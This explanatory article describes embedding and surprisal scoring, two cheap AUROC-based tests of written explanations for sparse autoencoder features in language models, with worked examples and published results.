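# Embedding and surprisal scores as cheap checks of feature explanations

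## Features, explanations and what a score measures

Embedding scoring and surprisal scoring are two automatic tests of short written descriptions of what goes on inside a language model. A description such as "names of months" is a claim that some internal unit of the model becomes active on texts that mention months. Each test checks the claim against texts on which the unit was active and texts on which it was not. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced both, along with three other tests. Most tests of this kind use a large model to judge each description, which gets expensive when there are millions of them, but these two don't need a model to write anything.

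### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Early interpretability researchers studied single neurons, each of which is one number in this vector, and found that most neurons are active in largely unrelated contexts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to take in an activation vector and reproduce it using only a few of its hidden units. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

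$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

where $x$ is the vector from the language model, $z$ is a much longer vector of hidden units, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity in $z$, so most entries of $z$ end up at zero. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty in their own version and simply keep the $k$ largest entries.

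Each entry of $z$ is a feature (some papers call it a "latent"). One of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied has about 131,000 features, and only a few dozen are active on a typical token. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

That training does not name the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity. Someone therefore still has to find out whether a feature corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

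### How a model writes an explanation

The idea of having another language model write the explanations comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe neurons, and OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, though most of the explanations scored poorly. Paulo and colleagues built a similar pipeline for SAE features. They first run the language model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then show the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) 40 activating contexts, which are 32-token stretches of text where the feature is active on at least one token. Delimiters mark the active tokens, and a list after each context gives their activation strengths. In one example from the prompt, the marked phrases are "over the moon",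 "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

EleutherAI, the research institute where three of the four authors work, maintains the explainer and all the scorers discussed below in an open-source library named delphi.

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, read delphi's explanations of the first 50 features of one SAE and found that 19 failed their criteria. Seven didn't properly cover the texts on which the feature was active. Another seven described the input text when the feature seemed to be about what the model would write next. Two were false; one gave "short substrings" for a feature active on tokens ending in "u". Fifty features from one layer is a small sample, and the criteria were their own, but the failures are enough to show why explanations need to be checked.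 Lamsiyah and colleagues treat an explanation as a hypothesis. On their scale, a label that only fits hand-picked activating examples has weak support, and one that predicts activity on unseen positive and negative examples has moderate support. Stronger support requires negative examples that are hard to distinguish from positive ones.

### The explanation as a classifier

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a binary classifier. It should let a reader tell whether the feature is active anywhere in a given context, regardless of how strongly.

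Their reason is that activations are sparse, with each feature active in less than 0.01% of contexts. They suggest that a crude predictor would capture most of the variance by outputting the feature's average nonzero activation when it predicts that the feature is active, and zero otherwise.

This is roughly right, though rarity alone doesn't get there. Suppose a feature is active with probability $p$, and its nonzero activations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The total variance is $p(1-p)\mu^2+p\sigma^2$, and a perfect yes-or-no predictor accounts for the first part of it, a share of

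$$\frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma^2}\;\approx\;\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}\quad\text{for small } p.$$

The share is 80% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 50% if the two are equal. So the argument also depends on the nonzero activations being fairly similar in strength, which will hold better for some features than for others.

A second argument for the classifier view, which doesn't depend on variances, is that a test that looks only at activating contexts cannot detect an explanation that is too broad. An EleutherAI blog post from July 2024 gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad. It has high recall, meaning that it picks out nearly all the activating contexts, but low precision, because most of the contexts it picks out are not activating. The explanation "the word stop after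 don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall.

Suppose a test set has 10 contexts with "don't stop", 10 with "won't stop" and 80 with other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop". The broad explanation picks out all 100, so its recall is 20/20 and its precision is 20/100. The narrow one picks out only the 10 with "don't stop", so its recall is 10/20 and its precision is 10/10.

While working on the 2023 OpenAI project, Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that explanations tended to be too broad. Gao and colleagues later reported that an explanation covering every "stop" got a high score under the project's test. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and features become more specific.

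### Ranking contexts with AUROC

Precision and recall need a yes or a no for each context. Embedding and surprisal scoring give a number instead, and there is no natural point at which the number turns into a yes. The usual way out is to look only at the order in which the numbers put the contexts. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen activating context ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. With $n_+$ activating contexts scored $s_i$ and $n_-$ non-activating ones scored $s_j$,

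$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big).$$

Here is the whole computation for the "stop" feature on four made-up contexts with made-up scores:

| Context | Feature active? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "please don't stop the music" | yes | 0.62 |
| "she won't stop calling me" | yes | 0.48 |
| "the bus stop was empty" | no | 0.55 |
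| "revenue rose in the third quarter" | no | 0.20 |

Pairing each of the two activating contexts with each of the two non-activating ones gives four pairs. The "don't stop" context scores higher than both non-activating ones (0.62 against 0.55 and 0.20). The "won't stop" context scores higher than the sentence about revenue but lower than the one about the bus stop. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5. Doubling every score or adding ten to each would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

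A weakness of AUROC is that the choice of non-activating contexts can reverse which of two explanations scores higher. Suppose a context scores 1 under an explanation if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier set with 80 other uses of "stop", the broad explanation fits every context, so all pairs are ties and its AUROC is 0.5, while the narrow one gets 0.75. If the 80 contexts are instead random texts, and one random text in a thousand contains "stop" in some other use, the broad explanation is wrong on an average of only a thousandth of the negatives. Its expected AUROC rises to 0.9995, while the narrow one's stays at 0.75.

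Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found the same problem more generally. They took correct concept labels, added as many false positives as there were true positives, and tested whether 18 metrics detected the errors. The area under the curve barely changed for units that are rarely active. They advise against relying on it alone and recommend metrics such as correlation or the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. SAE features are rarely active by design, so the warning applies fully to them.

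### Which contexts go into the test

The contexts that activate a feature most strongly tend to look clean and suggest an obvious pattern, but they are a tiny minority. Parkhamchuk and Payne put the weaker activations at over 98% of the total and describe them as much noisier. Paulo and colleagues therefore order a feature's activating contexts by activation strength, split the list into ten equal groups and draw ten contexts from each. Adding 100 non-activating contexts gives 200 contexts per feature and 10,000 pairs for the AUROC.

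What this catches is visible in one of their cases. An explainer that saw only the strongest contexts described a feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given contexts from the whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Tested on all deciles, the fuller explanation let a model classify 93% of contexts correctly, against 74% for the one about buffers. A test on the top decile alone might well have missed the difference. (Showing the explainer the whole range can backfire, though. For a feature about food and leftovers it produced a vague sentence on prepositions and articles, which did hardly better than chance.)

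Versions of this design are still in use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws up to 50 activating examples across four groups of activation strength, adds 50 random inactive ones and reports AUROC. It also runs a harder test in which the inactive examples activate a similar feature. This partly answers the objection about "stop".

### The judged scores

Embedding and surprisal scores, which take little compute, are judged against three tests in which a language model answers questions about the contexts. This model is called the scorer, and it need not be the model that wrote the explanation.

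Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, in which the scorer uses the explanation to predict how active the feature is on every token of a context. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. Researchers usually compute it on a mix of the most strongly activating contexts and random ones.

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a few whole contexts, then answers 1 or 0 for whether the feature is active in each. Paulo and colleagues show it five contexts at a time. The scorer doesn't have to find the active token, so an explanation can still score well if it describes the right kind of text but is wrong about the token.

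Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. Some tokens in each context are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. The marks are on active tokens in correct items and on other tokens in incorrect ones. Detection and fuzzing both yield an accuracy, often a balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on positive and negative items, so that chance is 0.5.

None of the three is the truth about a feature. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing runs for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features that runs a fork of EleutherAI's code. In most of the activating contexts there, the strongest activation is exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the explanation and returns "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the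 explanations reached 0.838. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. However, a rule that only counts marks, and so doesn't depend on their exact positions, still reached 0.969. Chen found no sign that the scorers had used the shortcut, though very few items could have revealed it. Still, a high fuzzing score on such items is not by itself evidence that the explanation is good. Detection shows the text unmarked, so rules that rely on the marks can't be used there.

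A judged score also depends on how well the scorer can use an explanation, not only on the explanation itself. Parkhamchuk and Payne had human experts write explanations, and for one feature the expert listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date", with the active word in each. This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the experts' explanations were more accurate and that the scorer handled the qualifications poorly. But they are judging their own experts' work, and Delphi's shorter explanation may have been better.

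Embedding and surprisal scoring compute each context's score directly from a similarity or a probability, without asking a model a question it could misread or having to parse its reply. In embedding scoring, an embedding model turns the explanation and each context into vectors, and the score is the similarity between the two. In surprisal scoring, a language model computes the log-probability of a context after the explanation and after an uninformative default, and the score is the difference between the two. Both methods then compute the AUROC from the ranking of the contexts by score.

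## Embedding scoring: does the explanation retrieve the right texts?

Embedding scoring treats an explanation as a search query and ranks contexts by how well they match it. If the explanation is good, the activating contexts should appear near the top.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A text embedding is a vector, usually of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, that represents a whole piece of text. The embedding model that computes it is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The individual numbers generally mean nothing on their own, so people compare whole vectors.

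The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths make no difference, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

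Paulo and colleagues used Stella, an embedding model with 400 million parameters. Its model card, NovaSearch's *stella_en_400M_v5*, includes code that turns a text into a single vector. The network produces one vector per token. The code averages these, multiplies the average by a matrix to get 1,024 numbers, and scales the result to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two texts is the dot product of their vectors. Every token counts equally in the average, whether or not the feature being tested is active on it.

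The card also gives an example with two questions and two passages. The question "What are some ways to reduce stress?" has a similarity of 0.84 with a passage about relieving stress and 0.30 with one about green tea. A question about the benefits of green tea has a similarity of 0.81 with the tea passage and 0.33 with the stress passage. So even a plainly irrelevant passage scores well above zero.

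### How an embedding model learns to retrieve

Developers train embedding models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Nomic trained its Embed Text V2 model on 1.6 billion pairs, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

The standard method is contrastive, meaning that the model learns to tell the right document from wrong ones. At each step it embeds a batch of queries and documents. For a query $q$ whose right document is $d^+$, the loss is

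$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q,d_j)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all the documents in the batch, including the right one, and $\tau$ is a small positive constant. In a batch of two documents with $\tau=0.05$, if the right document has a similarity of 0.50 and the wrong one 0.45, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.60 and 0.40, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss drops to 0.02.

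Adding 0.2 to both similarities would not change this loss. The training rewards a model for ranking documents correctly for a given query, but it doesn't fix the level of similarity that counts as a match. That suits AUROC, which also depends only on order. But a similarity of 0.5 could then be a clear match for one explanation and a clear miss for another.

Small embedding models can also learn from bigger ones. In *Jasper and Stella*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a "student" model on the outputs of several larger "teacher" models. Their Jasper model has 2 billion parameters and did about as well as top-ranked models with 7 billion on MTEB, a widely used collection of tests for embedding models.

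### The procedure

For one feature and one explanation, the steps are as follows.

1. Sample 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 random non-activating ones.
2. Embed each context as a document. The text goes in plain, with no marks on the active tokens and no instruction.
3. Embed the explanation as a query. It follows the instruction "Retrieve sentences that could be related to the explanation."
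4. Compute the cosine similarity between the query vector and each of the 200 document vectors.
5. Rank the contexts by similarity and report the AUROC.

Write $q(z)$ for the query vector of an explanation $z$, and $d(c)$ for the document vector of a context $c$. Then

$$s(z,c)=\cos\big(q(z),d(c)\big)$$

and the score is the AUROC of $s$ over the 200 contexts. The document vectors don't depend on the explanation, so a second explanation of the same feature needs only one new embedding and 200 dot products.

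Stella is designed to take an instruction on the query alone, but the wording used here is new. NovaSearch recommends one of two instructions for nearly every purpose, because those two account for the vast majority of the training data. One is for web searches and the other reads "Retrieve semantically similar text." An unfamiliar instruction could in principle give worse vectors. *Jasper and Stella* reports that after a change of instruction, most scores in a set of classification and clustering tasks moved by 0.005 or less. The largest change was a fall from 0.877 to 0.859 in classifying emotions. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they don't cover retrieval.

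The texts are probably a bigger mismatch. The passages in NovaSearch's demonstration are complete paragraphs, each written as if to answer its question. A context is 32 tokens cut from a web page, and it often starts and stops mid-sentence. An explanation also isn't much like a web search, because it describes a kind of text, often with phrases such as "words related to" that the contexts are unlikely to contain.

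The phrase "could be related to" in the instruction also sets a lenient standard, because a text can be related to an explanation without fitting it.

### A worked example

The paper by Paulo and colleagues includes the sample explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." (A tight end is an attacking player who both blocks and catches passes.) The contexts below and their labels come from the sample answers in the paper's detection prompt, but the similarities are invented.

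| Context | Feature active? | Similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "Getty Images Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss" | yes | 0.62 |
| "line, with the left side namely tackle Byron Bell at tackle and guard Amini" | yes | 0.41 |
| "Media Day 2015 LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks to the" | no | 0.45 |
| "names of months used in The Lord of the Rings: the" | no | 0.20 |

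The Gronkowski context ranks above both non-activating ones. The Byron Bell context ranks above the one about *The Lord of the Rings* but below the one about Isaiah Washington, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the score is 0.75.

The bad pair is at least partly the fault of the explanation rather than the embedding model. Defensive end is an American football position, so the context about Washington fits the first half of the explanation. Tackles and guards count as active in this example and a defensive end doesn't, which suggests a feature for attacking positions. "Attacking positions in American football" would have been a better explanation. Even with that explanation, Stella might not rank Bell above Washington, since both texts are about football players and their positions.

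As with the "stop" feature, random non-activating contexts would make this explanation look better. The same sample prompt has another negative, a fragment about which videos are eligible for ads. If that fragment replaced the Washington context and had any similarity below 0.41, the score would rise from 0.75 to 1 with the explanation unchanged.

### Does a bigger embedding model help?

Paulo and colleagues picked Stella because it was small and did well on MTEB. They also tried an embedding model with 7 billion parameters, more than 17 times as many as Stella, but it didn't significantly improve the scores. They consider the approach under-investigated, so these results are better read as preliminary.

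Model size matters more for the judged scores. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B model in scoring the same explanations, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.70.

Part of the reason may be that small embedding models have caught up, as the result for Jasper suggests. The method may also contribute. A detection scorer reads the explanation and the context together, so it can look for whatever the explanation mentions. An embedding model has to compress the context into one vector without seeing the explanation, and the score can't use any details lost in that step. A larger model has more capacity to work out what a text means, but it still has to compress the context in the same way.

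If that is right, the kind of embedding could matter more than its size. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that embeddings built from SAE features beat ordinary dense embeddings at retrieving texts by a property. Explanations often describe a property, such as "Occurrences of the word 'The' at the beginning of sentence", another sample explanation from Paulo and colleagues' prompts. However, using SAE features to check explanations of SAE features would be somewhat circular.

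The comparison between the 400-million-parameter and 7-billion-parameter embedding models also doesn't show which is better at distinguishing good explanations from bad ones, which is what a user would most like to know. It compares how high the scores are, but a better test wouldn't necessarily give higher scores, because it should score bad explanations low. Two models could produce the same median score even if one distinguished good explanations from bad ones much better.

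### Typical scores

Paulo and colleagues ran embedding scoring, detection and fuzzing on a test bed of more than 500 features, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. The standard version shows Llama 3.1 70B 40 contexts of 32 tokens and asks for an explanation without any written reasoning first. These are the median scores:

| Explanations | Embedding | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
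| Random | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Standard | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 16-token contexts | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 64-token contexts | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| With chain of thought | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| From 10 contexts | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| From the strongest contexts only | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| By Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| By Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| By a human (100 features) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

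The embedding and detection columns can be compared, although the first is in AUROC and the second in accuracy. For a scorer that only answers yes or no, with ties counting half, AUROC is the average of its success rates on the activating and non-activating contexts. With 100 of each, that average equals the accuracy. So detection, at 0.74, separates the contexts better than embedding scoring, at 0.67, even though it has only two possible answers per context. The fuzzing column isn't comparable in this way because the fuzzing questions are about marked tokens.

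Embedding scores vary widely around the medians. The middle half of the standard explanations score between 0.57 and 0.80, and the middle half of the random ones score between 0.44 and 0.57. A cut-off at 0.57 would therefore reject three quarters of the random explanations and a quarter of the standard ones. Some of those standard explanations are no doubt bad and should be rejected. Detection scores still overlap less, since the upper quartile for random explanations is 0.58 and the lower quartile for standard ones is 0.63.

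The spread among random explanations is larger than sampling alone would produce. If similarity had nothing to do with whether a context was activating, the AUROC from 100 contexts of each kind would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{100+100+1}{12\cdot100\cdot100}}\approx0.041$$

and half of the scores would lie between about 0.47 and 0.53. The likely cause of the extra spread is subject matter. Suppose a feature is active mostly in sports reports. A random explanation that happens to mention athletes will then score above 0.5, and one about legal contracts may well score below it. A score of 0.6 could mean that the explanation is roughly on the right subject and nothing more.

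A difference of a few hundredths between two scores is therefore weak evidence for a single feature. Medians are more stable, with a standard error of roughly 0.01 for 500 features and this much spread. The standard explanations score 0.67 in some of the paper's tables and 0.68 in others, with identical detection scores, so a gap of 0.01 is too small to interpret.

Paulo and colleagues conclude that context length made no significant difference, but the median embedding score falls steadily, from 0.70 at 16 tokens to 0.67 at 32 and 0.65 at 64. They describe context length as the length of the examples shown to the explainer. If the test contexts got longer as well, Stella's averaging over tokens would explain the decline. A single active token contributes 1/16 of the average in a 16-token context but only 1/64 in a 64-token context, and the other tokens may be about something else.

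According to the paper's text, scores rise slightly with chain of thought, in which the explainer writes out its reasoning before the explanation. In the paper's table, however, fuzzing stays at 0.76, detection falls from 0.74 to 0.73, and the embedding score falls from 0.68 to 0.65. Chain of thought also slows the explainer considerably, so these results give little reason to use it.

Embedding scoring also favors a different choice of contexts to show the explainer. In that comparison, explanations written from the strongest contexts alone get the highest median embedding score, 0.70, against 0.68 for contexts drawn from every decile and 0.66 for a random draw. The same explanations score lowest on detection and fuzzing. They tend to be too narrow, like the one about buffers, but they are also often more concise and specific. That may make them better search queries, in which case the embedding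 score would depend partly on how an explanation is written. The gaps are small, but a researcher who tuned the pipeline on embedding scores alone would go back to showing only the strongest contexts, which the paper advises against.

Some of the other results are less surprising. Going from 10 contexts to 40 raises the embedding median from 0.64 to 0.68, and going to 60 doesn't raise it further. Llama 3.1 8B writes worse explanations than the 70B model by all three measures. Human explanations have the highest embedding median, 0.71, but people explained only 100 features, so the standard error there is closer to 0.02.

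Paulo and colleagues ran detection and fuzzing on an SAE with random weights, whose features nobody would expect to mean much, and got median scores of 0.54 and 0.55. They give no embedding score for this SAE. One would be a useful baseline, because a feature with random weights might still be active on texts that share a subject, and an explanation that named the subject could then score above chance.

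### What the score leaves out

Sampling by decile ensures that weak activations are included, but the AUROC weights all activating contexts equally, however strongly the feature is active in them. Because every decile supplies ten contexts, the score is the average of ten AUROCs, each comparing one decile with the same 100 non-activating contexts. An explanation that gets 0.9 on each of the top five deciles and 0.5 on each of the bottom five therefore scores 0.7, the same as one that gets 0.7 on all ten, even though the first does no better than chance on weak activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gives reason to expect such differences. It compares the embeddings of contexts with each other and found that contexts from the highest decile were the easiest to tell from non-activating ones. The ten AUROCs could be reported separately without computing more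 embeddings.

The score also does not depend on which token in a text the feature is active on. Suppose one feature is active on "tight" and another on "end", both only in texts containing "tight end". If the two features are scored on the same contexts, any explanation gets the same score for both, even if it is right about one and wrong about the other. Detection has the same limitation, but fuzzing and simulation do not.

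The score also doesn't come with a threshold for calling a context a match. In the football example, Gronkowski counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5, but Bell doesn't. At 0.4 both count, but so does Washington, wrongly. The AUROC is 0.75 whichever threshold is used.

That is fine for comparing explanations, but it can mislead anyone who wants to use an explanation to find a feature's contexts in ordinary text. Suppose some threshold accepts 80% of activating contexts and 5% of the others, which would be much better than is typical for an explanation. If the feature is active in one context in 10,000, a search through a million contexts would find 80 of the 100 activating ones, along with about 50,000 non-activating ones.

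## Surprisal scoring: does the explanation make the text easier to predict?

Surprisal scoring gives a language model the explanation followed by the context, whereas embedding scoring turns each into a vector separately and then compares them. The score measures how much the explanation helps the model predict the context. A good explanation should make an activating context easier to predict, just as knowing that a passage is about American football makes the words "tight end" less surprising to a reader.

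### Surprisal and cross-entropy loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The surprisal of the actual next token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6 nats, and one with a probability of 1 has zero.

The probability of a whole context $c$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the surprisals add up:

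$$-\log p(c)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(c_t\mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

Cross-entropy loss is this sum divided by the number of tokens $T$. Developers train language models to minimise this loss, so any such model can compute it without changes. A 32-token context with a loss of 2.5 nats per token has a total surprisal of 80 nats.

### The information value of an explanation

Write $z$ for the explanation and $z_0$ for a fixed, uninformative default explanation. Paulo and colleagues define the information value of $z$ for a context $c$ as

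$$v(z,c)=\log p(c\mid z)-\log p(c\mid z_0)$$

The information value is positive if the context is more probable after the explanation than after the default, "Various unrelated sentences." A value of 3 nats means that the context is about 20 times as probable after the explanation, since $e^3\approx20$.

A good explanation should have a higher information value on activating contexts than on non-activating ones. The surprisal score is the AUROC for distinguishing the two groups by information value.

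The procedure for one feature and one explanation goes like this.

1. Sample 200 contexts in the same way as for embedding scoring.
2. Start a prompt with a line announcing a description of some feature of text and a list of examples that contain it. Add a few finished cases, each with a description and some sentences that fit it.
3. Add the explanation as the next description, followed by one context, and compute the model's loss on the tokens of that context.
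4. Put the default in place of the explanation and compute the loss on the same context again.
5. Subtract the loss with the explanation from the loss with the default, repeat for all 200 contexts and report the AUROC.

The model is the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so the prompt needs completed examples. Their descriptions cover the Antichrist and the Apocalypse, four-digit years, banking, and the word "The" at the start of a sentence. From these examples, the model can learn that the sentences under a description will fit it and that they may be fragments, since one of the "sentences" with a four-digit year is just "20, 2013 at 7:41 pm Martin Smith".

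### Why subtract the default?

This example reuses the explanation about American football positions, its two activating contexts, and two of its non-activating contexts. The log-probabilities are invented.

| Context | Feature active? | Log-probability after default | Log-probability after explanation | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gronkowski, tight end | yes | −71 | −59 | 12 |
| Bell, tackle | yes | −88 | −85 | 3 |
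| Washington, defensive end | no | −70 | −65 | 5 |
| Videos eligible for ads | no | −48 | −52 | −4 |

Only Bell and Washington are in the wrong order, so the score is again 0.75.

Without the subtraction, the ranking would use the fourth column. The context about ads would come first, at −52, even though the explanation made it less probable. Gronkowski would be second, Washington third and Bell last, which puts only one of the four pairs in the right order and gives an AUROC of 0.25. The ads context scores high because its words and their order are ordinary. The Bell context is full of names that are very hard to predict, so it would score low under almost any explanation.

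This would happen with real contexts too, because some stretches of text are far more predictable than others, and the differences are large compared with anything a one-line description could add. Suppose the log-probabilities after the default have a standard deviation of 20 nats across contexts, and the information values average 5 nats higher on activating contexts than on non-activating ones, with a standard deviation of 4 nats in each group. If both quantities are normally distributed and independent of each other, ranking by information value gives an AUROC of 0.81, and ranking by raw log-probability gives 0.57.

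### The link to mutual information

The information value looks a lot like pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(c;z)=\log\frac{p(c\mid z)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the marginal probability of the context, which is its probability averaged over all the explanations that might precede it, weighted by how common each explanation is. Averaging the PMI over all pairs gives the mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

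If the default gave every context exactly its marginal probability, the information value would be the PMI. In general there is an extra term:

$$v(z,c)=\mathrm{pmi}(c;z)+\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c\mid z_0)}$$

The extra term depends on the context but not on the explanation. It therefore cancels when we compare two explanations on the same context, and the difference between their information values equals the difference between their PMIs. But surprisal scoring ranks many contexts under a single explanation, so the extra term can change the order.

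For example, suppose the default puts the log probability of chat logs 4 nats below its marginal value and gets all other text right. Every chat log then gets 4 extra nats, whatever the explanation. If a feature is active mostly in chat logs, an explanation unrelated to them could still score well above 0.5. Chat logs would get the same 4 nats under a second explanation of the feature, so comparing the two explanations is safer than trusting either score by itself.

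### Usable information

The information value also differs from mutual information because real models can't use all the information they are given. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the plans they describe but don't help an opponent who can't decrypt them. The paper proposes a measure called V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of models $\mathcal{V}$ can use. If $\mathcal{V}$ is unrestricted, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

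Surprisal scoring is a better fit for explanations because an explanation is only useful if a reader can use it, and this score measures how much the explanation helps one particular model, Llama 3.1 70B, predict the text.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single examples. They were working on classification, where the input is a sentence and the target is a label, and wanted to know which examples are hard for a model. If the explanation takes the place of the input and the context takes the place of the label, their pointwise V-information (PVI) is

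$$\mathrm{PVI}(z\to c)=\log_2 g'[z](c)-\log_2 g[\varnothing](c)$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty input. This has the same form as the information value, apart from the use of bits instead of nats.

The models differ, though. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune the same starting model twice, once with the inputs to get $g'$ and once with every input blanked out to get $g$. Because $g$ learns only how common each target is, it estimates the marginal probability. Surprisal scoring uses one fixed model with two prompts, without fine-tuning. That model has not been trained on what "Various unrelated sentences" should mean for this collection of texts.

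A second consequence is that the average effect of an explanation can be negative. PVI can be negative for a single example, which, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, means that the model would have done better to ignore the input. But V-information, the average of PVI, can't be negative, because its definition requires that some model in the family can ignore the input. A fixed model with a prompt has no such guarantee, so a long and clumsy explanation could make it worse at predicting nearly everything. The surprisal score wouldn't show this if predictions got worse by the same amount for all contexts, since the AUROC depends only on their order.

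*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) came closer to surprisal scoring. It replaced the two fine-tuned models with two few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples. One prompt included the inputs, and the other left them all blank, even in the solved examples. Surprisal scoring leaves nothing blank in its solved examples, so when the model reaches the default, it has just seen several descriptions that closely fitted their sentences.

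Lu and colleagues also tested how much the values depend on the examples in the prompt, using seven datasets and models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The median correlation between the old and new values was 0.71 when they swapped one set of examples for another, and 0.74 when they changed the number of examples. They regard this as considerable consistency, but the correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of cases when they swapped the examples and 30% when they changed the number, which is a lot if the aim is to judge individual features. Their targets were single tokens standing for labels, so the figures may not carry over to contexts of 32 tokens. Even so, the figures are a good reason to repeat a surprisal score with different solved examples before relying on it.

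### How intervention scoring differs

Intervention scoring, another of the five tests that Paulo and colleagues introduced, also subtracts one log-probability from another, but it scores the explanation given the text instead of the text given the explanation. The language model under study continues a set of prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer reads each continuation and computes the log-probability of the explanation, and the score is the average increase due to the intervention. Because this tests what the feature makes the model write, it suits features such as one they found that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. With exact PMI the direction of the conditioning wouldn't matter, because $p(c\mid z)/p(c)$ equals $p(z\mid c)/p(z)$. Usable information does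 depend on direction, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, since a model may be better at continuing from a description than at guessing the description from the text. The texts differ too, since intervention scoring uses generated continuations and surprisal scoring uses contexts from a corpus.

### The wording of the default

Paulo and colleagues think their surprisal setup could be improved, and they call their use of Llama 3.1 70B base a first approach. They also left surprisal out when they compared explainers, prompts and context lengths, choosing scores that were quick to compute and easy to interpret. We therefore have to rely mostly on reasoning to judge the likely effect of each design choice.

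Rewording the default can change the AUROC only if it shifts the log-probability of some contexts more than others. In a diagram of the method, Paulo and colleagues contrast the football explanation with "Sentences about dogs" instead of the real default. This works as an illustration but would be a poor default in practice. For example, a feature might be active on pets and have the explanation "Mentions of pets". If a context about a dog has a log-probability of −52 after the explanation and −60 after "Various unrelated sentences", its information value is 8. If using "Sentences about dogs" instead raises the second figure to −50, the information value falls to −2, and the explanation loses credit for a context that it describes correctly.

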